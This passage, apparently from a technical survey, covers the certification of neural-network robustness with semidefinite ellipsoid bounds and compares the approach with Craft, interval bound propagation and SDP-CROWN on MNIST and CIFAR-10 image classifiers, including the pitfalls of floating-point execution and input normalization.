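Small perturbation sets produce badly scaled programs. If the input of the running example ranges over [−0.001, 0.001], the exact multipliers are s = 10⁶ and τ = −2 × 10⁶, while the constant term of the certificate is still 1. A relative error of 10⁻⁸ in τ changes the off-diagonal entry of R by 0.01, so the repair requires ρ ≈ 0.01. If we measure the outputs in units of 0.001, the same relative error requires only ρ = 3 × 10⁻⁸.

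Typical symptoms are a large ρ, multipliers that differ by many orders of magnitude, and warnings about slow progress. Shifting and scaling the variables to [−1, 1] before calling the solver usually helps. We can rescale the scores too, since this doesn't change which ellipsoid has the least volume.

Without bounds on the hidden neurons, the program still gives a valid result in exact arithmetic, but it loses the interval constraints and the ellipsoid may be very large. The repair also fails, because B is infinite and even a tiny negative eigenvalue could make vᵀRv arbitrarily negative. In that case, we can solve the program again with R ⪰ κI for a small κ > 0, which leaves room for rounding errors. For the kissing number, minimum eigenvalues around 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁰ worked well.

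Loose bounds on the variables are better than none, but they make the correction larger. The *VSDP 2020 manual* (Jansson, 2022), which documents a software package for rigorous SDP bounds, gives an example. Without bounds on the variables, the package re-solved a slightly perturbed problem and enclosed the optimal value in an interval of width 8.2 × 10⁻⁶. With bounds of 10⁵, it didn't need the extra solve, but the interval was about 40 times as wide.

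Wrong neuron bounds are more dangerous than missing ones. If we compute bounds for one ball and reuse them on a larger ball, some of the constraints may be false. The solver still succeeds and R still passes the eigenvalue test, but the ellipsoid may be too small to contain every output.

### Wrong input normalization

Chen and colleagues trained their MNIST network on images normalized by subtracting the mean, 0.1307, from each pixel value (between 0 and 1) and dividing by the standard deviation, σ = 0.3081. A perturbation of size ε in pixel units therefore has size ε/σ at the network's input, so the correct radius for ε = 0.1 is 0.325.

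If we enter 0.1 instead, the program certifies a ball of radius 0.031 in pixel units, less than a third of what we intended. The solver's output doesn't show the mistake, because the certificate is a correct proof about the smaller ball. The only sign may be a suspiciously high certification rate. We also have to convert the limits of the brightness scale in the same way, from [0, 1] to [−0.42, 2.82].

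Colour images are often normalized with a different σ for each channel, which turns an L2 ball in pixel units into an ellipsoid at the network's input. It is safest to absorb the normalization into the first layer's weights and biases, so that x, ε and the brightness limits stay in pixel units.

### Networks that run in floating point

Even a perfect certificate describes the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that exact arithmetic does not help, because the verifier is still checking the wrong function. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász et al. built networks that detect such features of their environment and change their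 behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier they tested.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much floating-point execution matters for ordinary networks. The certifier uses exact arithmetic to multiply the perturbation radius ε by a bound on how fast the margins can change. For three normally trained image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a search at the standard radii found none.

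Murray then added 10⁶ to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic the network barely changes, but single-precision numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding errors are much larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. An ellipsoid computed for the real-arithmetic network doesn't rule out such counterexamples either.

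The remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. For a feedforward network, Murray computes a bound D_ℓ on the distance between the real and floating-point values of layer ℓ, for all inputs in an L2 ball at once. The recursion is

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ,  D₀ = 0,

where α_ℓ is slightly larger than the norm of the layer's weight matrix and β_ℓ bounds the layer's new rounding errors. A further check rules out overflow. The last layer gives a bound E_i on the error in each margin. Murray's test subtracts an error bound twice, once at the original input and once for the whole ball, because it starts from a margin computed in floating point. The ellipsoid already bounds the real margin everywhere, so we only need δ_i + E_i < 0.

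These error bounds hold for any order of summation, which answers part of the objection by Szász and colleagues. However, they depend strongly on the number format. For a sum of 784 products, the relative error factor is about 0.005% in single precision and 47% in 16-bit half precision. Worst-case bounds like these are therefore of little use for networks that run in half precision.

A monDEQ has another source of error, because software finds its hidden values by iteration and stops early. Suppose that the computed vector ẑ differs from ReLU(Wẑ + Ux + u) by a residual of length at most κ. The slope restriction and strong monotonicity then give

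‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖/m)κ.

The stopping tolerance can matter more than rounding, and the bound on κ must hold for every input in X.

We could also verify the program code, including its rounding, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without models of the mathematical library functions, CBMC gave 371 correct and 121 incorrect answers and left the rest undecided. ESBMC gave no incorrect answers but left 750 tasks undecided.

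### Sampling and attacks

Two quick tests can expose mistakes that the eigenvalue check misses. The simpler one is to draw inputs from X, run the network and check that ‖Qy + b‖ ≤ 1 for every output y. The certificate is wrong if any output lies outside the ellipsoid by more than the rounding error in y, but passing the test doesn't prove the certificate right, because inputs we didn't try could still give outputs outside the ellipsoid.

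Random samples can fail to expose a fault. In the worked repair, the solver's faulty disk misses only the outputs with |x| > 0.999, so a hundred uniformly random inputs would have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, while testing the endpoints always exposes it. Random sampling is much weaker in high dimensions. If a score depends equally on 784 pixels, a random corner of an L∞ ball typically changes it by only 1/28 of the maximum. Gradient ascent is a better way to search for inputs that maximize ‖Qf(x) + b‖.

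Sampling can reveal false neuron bounds, sign errors and a missing bias, but not a wrong ε if the samples come from a ball defined by that same ε.

The other test is to attack every certified image. If an attack finds an input in X that changes the predicted class, at least one of the certificate and the attack is wrong. An independent attack library that works in pixel units can therefore catch a normalization error. A failed attack does not prove that the certificate is valid, and a successful attack on an uncertified image does not indicate an error.

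We should compare the certification and attack results image by image. Chen and colleagues note that the share of certified images can't exceed the share that survives the attack, but these shares can satisfy that limit even if the attack succeeds on some certified images.

An apparent contradiction may also come from the attack. Rounding or clipping can push the altered image slightly outside the ball, so we should recompute its distance in exact arithmetic. Some attack tools also count an image as successfully attacked if the network misclassified it from the start, but a certificate only guarantees that the prediction stays the same. If the contradiction remains after these checks, we can evaluate the altered image in higher precision. If the prediction returns to the original class, the contradiction probably came from rounding in the deployed network. Otherwise, the error is more likely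 in the constraints, the normalization or the repair.

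## Certification rates, running times and competing methods

In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested the ellipsoid on a trained image classifier, alongside a direct margin bound, a bound based on Lipschitz constants and an attack. The classifier was the monDEQ with 784 inputs, 87 hidden neurons and monotonicity constant m = 20, and it was not trained for robustness. They used the first 100 MNIST test images and solved order-1 programs with MOSEK on a laptop with 32 GB of memory.

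### The MNIST experiment

The first three result columns give the number of images certified out of 100, and the last gives the number on which the attack failed. Every ε is in pixel units.

| Perturbation set | Ellipsoid | Direct margin bound | Lipschitz bound | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ε = 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| L∞, ε = 0.01 | 92 | 99 | 24 | 99 |
| L∞, ε = 0.05 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 82 |
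| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Time | 500 s per image | up to 1,350 s per image | 1,500 s in total | – |

The network misclassifies one of the 100 images, so the best possible score is 99. The ellipsoid and the direct bound both score 99 for the L2 ball, so this row can't show which is tighter. A larger radius might have produced different scores, but Chen and colleagues tested only one L2 radius.

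For L∞ balls at ε = 0.01, the ellipsoid fails to certify seven images that the direct bound certifies. At ε = 0.05, the direct bound certifies 24 images and the ellipsoid certifies none. A direct bound certifies every image that any ellipsoid certifies from the same constraints at the same order (proved in the section on margins), so a better objective than volume could raise the ellipsoid's count at ε = 0.05 to at most 24. Certifying more images would require more constraints or a higher order.

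At ε = 0.05, the direct bound certifies 24 images and the attack fails on 82, which leaves 58 undecided. Some of these are undecided because the attack was weak. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), Müller, Fischer and colleagues attacked the same network with 20 restarts per target class and more varied starting points. Their attack failed on 75 images instead of 82 at ε = 0.05, and on 8 instead of 15 at ε = 0.1.

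The rates are also imprecise because only 100 images were tested. The 95% confidence interval for 24 certified images runs from 16% to 34%, and a score of 0 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. These intervals don't account for variation between networks, since only one was tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that monDEQs are less robust in L∞ than classical networks, which others had certified on MNIST at ε = 0.1. But Raghunathan and colleagues had trained those classical networks for robustness, so the difference may come from the training rather than the architecture.

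The ellipsoid requires solving one semidefinite program, which takes about 500 seconds, while the direct bound requires up to nine, which take about 150 seconds each. The matrices are almost the same size (882 and 872 rows), so the ellipsoid program probably takes longer because of its log det objective or because of the software, since Chen and colleagues wrote it in Matlab and the direct bound in Julia.

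The ellipsoid method is faster than the direct bound mainly on images that pass certification. When Müller and colleagues reran the direct bound, its average time fell from 1,388 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 214 seconds at ε = 0.1, presumably because the code stops at the first rival class that it can't rule out. If their computer was about as fast as the laptop, then at ε = 0.1 the direct bound takes less than half as long as the ellipsoid method.

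### The Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz constant of the network is a number L such that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′ in some large region. Moving the input a distance of at most ε from x\* changes each score by at most εL, so the prediction can't change if the smallest margin at x\* is greater than 2εL. Once we know L, testing another image takes only one run of the network and one comparison.

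To bound L, Chen and colleagues differentiate the network. Let S be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes, with 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Differentiating z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u) gives dz = S(W dz + U dx), so

dy = C(I − SW)⁻¹SU dx.

The largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector, over all slopes that occur, is a valid L. The slopes satisfy quadratic constraints of their own,

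s_i(1 − s_i) ≥ 0,  s_i a_i ≥ 0,  (s_i − 1)a_i ≥ 0,

and auxiliary variables replace the inverse. The resulting problem has 1,936 variables, about twice as many as the other two programs, but we only need to solve it once per norm. (The 1,500 seconds in the table is a rounded figure. The same paper also gives 1,757 seconds for L2 and 1,899 for L∞.)

The inequality ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δx‖/m from the second section gives a simpler Lipschitz constant for L2, L = ‖C‖‖U‖/m, without any optimization. For this network it equals 4.80, and half an hour of semidefinite programming only lowers it to 4.67. The SDP helps much more in L∞, where it gives 109. The simple bound there is 824 because converting between the norms introduces a factor of 28.

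These constants explain the rates in the table. Normalization turns ε = 0.01 into 0.0325 at the network's input, so the L∞ test requires a margin of 7.1, which 24 images have. At ε = 0.05 it requires 35, which none have. The L2 test at ε = 0.1 requires 3.0, and 91 images pass. A margin of 2.1 would be enough for that test, because a margin is a linear function of the scores whose coefficient vector has length √2, so in L2 it changes by at most √2εL.

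### Craft: enclosing the fixed points of a monDEQ

Müller and colleagues' verifier, Craft, certifies more images than the direct bound on this network and is much faster. Software evaluates a monDEQ by starting from some vector and repeating an update until the hidden values settle. Craft applies the same update to a whole set of hidden values, rounding outward so that the new set contains every possible result.

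If the new set at some step lies inside the previous one, all later iterates stay inside the new set for every input in X. The iterates converge to the true hidden values and the set is closed, so it contains those values too. Craft can then shrink the set with further updates, because an update does not move a true solution.

Standard program analysis keeps every intermediate state in the set, which makes the set too large. Müller and colleagues show this on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons that predicts class 1 when y = z₁ − z₂ is positive. For an L∞ ball of radius 0.05 around (0.2, 0.5), y ranges from 0.015 to 0.062. Craft proves that y is positive, but the standard analysis does not, because the interval it returns contains 0.

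The sets have the form

{q + Gν + Dη : all entries of ν and η lie in [−1, 1]},

where G is a square invertible matrix and D is diagonal. Without D this would be a zonotope, and without G a box. Checking whether one such set contains another takes on the order of p³ operations for p hidden neurons, while an approximate check for general zonotopes takes p⁶. In 40 dimensions, the faster check was over 10,000 times as fast and on average only 1.8% less precise.

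The next table compares the direct bound with Craft on the 87-neuron network for L∞ balls. Both columns come from Müller and colleagues. Their rerun of the direct bound certified one fewer image at ε = 0.01 than Chen and colleagues reported.

| ε | Attack failed | Direct bound | Time | Craft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1,388 s | 99 | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1,187 s | 98 | 2.7 s |
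| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 s | 30 | 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 | 388 s | 5 | 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 s | 0 | 9.8 s |

Craft is never worse in this table, and at ε = 0.02 it certifies every image that survives the attack. It runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which accounts for part of the difference in running times, but a factor of 1,000 at ε = 0.01 is too large for hardware alone to explain.

Craft also competes with the ellipsoid as a description of the output set. The outputs are affine in the hidden values, so Craft's final set gives an outer set for the outputs. With a = e_i − e_k as before, a rival's largest lead on it is

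aᵀ(Cq + c) + ‖GᵀCᵀa‖₁ + ‖DCᵀa‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. We can therefore answer many linear questions from one computation, which was the main reason for computing an ellipsoid. Craft does tune some of its parameters to the margin in question. Without one of these tuning steps, it certified 24 images at ε = 0.05 in about 8 seconds each, as many as the direct bound and 24 more than the ellipsoid.

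The network, norm and radii are the same for all of these methods, so the ranking is sound for this network in L∞. The ranking doesn't extend to L2, because Müller and colleagues tested only L∞ balls. Craft doesn't guarantee that one of its sets will eventually fall inside an earlier one, although this happened for all 100 images on each of the seven networks in the main tests.

### Interval bounds and training for certification

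Instead of building a better verifier for existing networks, we can train networks that a simple verifier handles well. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, do this with interval bounds, which they obtain as the solution of a second equilibrium equation. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, use the same idea and write the equation as

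z_up = ReLU(W₊z_up + W₋z_low + t_up),
z_low = ReLU(W₊z_low + W₋z_up + t_low).

Here W₊ and W₋ contain the positive and negative entries of W, and t_up and t_low are upper and lower bounds on Ux + u over the perturbation set. This is ordinary interval propagation through infinitely many copies of one layer. It takes about as much computation as evaluating a network with twice as many hidden neurons.

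The iteration converges if the largest singular value of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1. Chen and colleagues' network is far from meeting this condition. Since m = 20, every diagonal entry of W is at most 1 − 20 = −19, so the largest singular value of |W| is at least 19. Müller and colleagues found valid boxes for this network with a different update, but the boxes were too large to certify any image at ε = 0.05. Interval bounds therefore require a suitable network. Wei and Kolter restrict the form of W so that the second equation always has exactly one solution, while Li and colleagues keep W close to a scaled orthogonal matrix.

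Both papers train networks to have small interval bounds. Wei and Kolter report L∞ robustness comparable to that of feedforward networks of similar size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Li and colleagues report that their network is correct and certified at ε = 8/255 in L∞ on about 35% of test images, compared with 33% for Wei and Kolter's. With a shorter training run it reaches 32.8%, compared with 31.2% for a seven-layer convolutional network. That convolutional network misclassifies 57% of the unaltered images, so training for certification greatly reduces accuracy.

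We can't compare these rates with the ellipsoid's, because the dataset, the radius and the training all differ. But they show that a monDEQ-like network can have certified L∞ robustness at a radius of 0.031 on images harder to classify than MNIST's. Li and colleagues point out that the method of Chen and colleagues would be no use for such training, because training needs new bounds at every step.

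Randomized smoothing creates a new classifier that adds random noise to the input many times and predicts the most common class. The new classifier's robustness is guaranteed only with high probability. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies this method to equilibrium networks. As Müller and colleagues note, smoothing is slow both to certify and to use, and it is even slower when every noisy copy requires solving an equation.

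### SDP-CROWN: semidefinite bounds inside linear bound propagation

For feedforward networks, the fastest verifiers propagate linear bounds. They work backwards from a margin, replacing each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, until they have a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. A single formula gives the minimum of that function over a ball. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bound.

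The method works well for L∞ balls but poorly for L2 balls, because each line has to be valid over the whole range of its neuron. This in effect replaces the L2 ball with the box around it, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the slopes from bound propagation and improve only the constant term. Suppose that the numbers a entering a layer lie in a ball of radius ρ around â, and that the later layers give these neurons the weights p. For given slopes g, we need a constant h such that pᵀReLU(a) ≥ gᵀa + h on the whole ball. They prove that for every λ > 0 we can take

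h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖â‖²) + (1/λ)Σφ_i²],
φ_i = min(p_i − g_i − λâ_i, g_i + λâ_i, 0).

They derive this from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, but we can also prove it directly with the S-procedure. Let z = ReLU(a) and n = z − a, so that, as before, z_i ≥ 0, n_i ≥ 0 and z_i n_i = 0. Subtracting ½λ(ρ² − ‖a − â‖²), which is nonnegative on the ball, from pᵀz − gᵀa leaves

−½λ(ρ² − ‖â‖²) + Σ[(p_i − g_i − λâ_i)z_i + (g_i + λâ_i)n_i + ½λ(z_i² + n_i²)].

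For t ≥ 0, the expression qt + ½λt² is at least −min(q, 0)²/(2λ). Each bracket is therefore at least −φ_i²/(2λ), and adding these bounds gives h.

The multiplier λ is the only new parameter for the layer, whereas a full SDP has a matrix entry for every pair of neurons. On the unit disk around 0, the exact minimum of −ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂) is −√2, or about −1.41. Bound propagation uses the slopes (−½, −½) and the constant −1, which gives a lower bound of −1.71. With the same slopes and the best λ, the constant becomes −0.71 and the lower bound equals the exact minimum. For a single layer and a ball centred at 0, the new constant can be smaller in magnitude by a factor of up to √n.

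A deep network also needs a ball for each hidden layer. Chiu and colleagues calculate its radius by multiplying the input radius by the norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. The centre should be the values that the network computes at that layer for the original input, but their appendix gives it as the product of these matrices and the original input, which leaves out the ReLUs. The balls stay small only if the norms are small, so Chiu and colleagues retrained every test network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

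The table gives the percentage of 200 test images that each network classifies correctly and each method certifies, for L2 balls. The first three networks classify MNIST and the others CIFAR-10. The neuron counts include inputs and outputs, and the Lipschitz column uses the product of the layers' norms.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Attack failed | SDP-CROWN | Time | α-CROWN | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
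| MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 2.5 s | 1.5 | 29 |
| ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 12 s | 0 | 77.5 |
| ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 | 88 s | 0 | 77 |
| CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 | 12 s | 7.5 | 39 |
| CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 16 s | 0 | 33 |
| CNN-C | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47 | 42.5 | 10 s | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| ConvSmall | 7,934 | 24/255 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 9 s | 6 | 33 |
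| ConvDeep | 9,838 | 24/255 | 50.5 | 46 | 25 s | 22.5 | 39.5 |
| ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 73 s | 2.5 | 47.5 |

SDP-CROWN is much better than α-CROWN on every network. It beats the product of norms by only 2.5 to 4 points on MNIST, and by 6 to 16.5 points on CIFAR-10. These networks suit both methods because the retraining keeps that product small. They are also less accurate than usual. The three MNIST networks classify 79% to 89.5% of images correctly, compared with 99% for the monDEQ.

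On the smallest network, a full SDP was feasible and certified 53% of the images, almost as many as survived the attack. SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5%, but took 2.5 seconds per image instead of about 18 minutes. Bound propagation with branching and cutting planes certified 41% at 173 seconds per image, but on most of the larger networks it certified far fewer images than SDP-CROWN.

An extension replaces the balls with ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. For example, if a layer has weight rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) and its input lies in the unit disk, the numbers entering the neurons fill a tilted ellipse of area π, or 3.14. The smallest disk with the same centre that contains this ellipse has radius 1.618 and area 8.22. The paper's formula for the extension gives an ellipse with semi-axes 0.851 and 1.902 and area 5.08. Most of the remaining excess area comes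 from not allowing the ellipse to tilt. The radii printed in the paper are too small to contain the true ellipse.

Chiu and colleagues also show how to intersect these ellipsoids with the boxes from bound propagation, but they report no experiments on either extension. Their ellipsoids enclose the values entering a layer and only help to bound a margin, so they don't replace an outer ellipsoid for the outputs. They tested feedforward networks, while Chen and colleagues tested a monDEQ. Both used the L2 norm but with different radii, so we can't tell from these results which method would certify more on the same problem.

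### How large the networks can be

Running time becomes a problem before MOSEK's limit of about 5,000 matrix rows. For a CIFAR-10 monDEQ with 3,072 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, the ellipsoid program's matrix would have 3,283 rows. If running time grows with the cube of the number of rows, one image would take about seven hours on the same laptop. Craft takes 17 seconds per image for a network of this size, and it certified 22 of the 36 images that survived the attack at ε = 2/255 in L∞. The largest monDEQ that Müller and colleagues tested has 800 hidden neurons and takes 41 seconds per image.

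First-order methods can solve larger SDPs than MOSEK can. They replace the solver's large matrix factorizations with repeated forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Chen and colleagues considered such a method for monDEQs, but each backward pass would require solving a fixed-point equation. Chiu and colleagues consider full SDPs too slow beyond about 10,000 neurons, even for feedforward networks with good solvers and GPUs. Tighter constraints lower this limit further, as the running times for ACAS Xu showed.

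Linear bound propagation works on much larger networks. According to Chen and colleagues, by 2021 the verifier GPUPoly could handle a network with a million neurons and 34 layers. Many top-ranked tools in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, also rely on bound propagation. SDP-CROWN's largest test network has 65,546 neurons and 2.47 million weights. A single order-1 program for that network would need a matrix with 13 times as many rows as MOSEK can handle.
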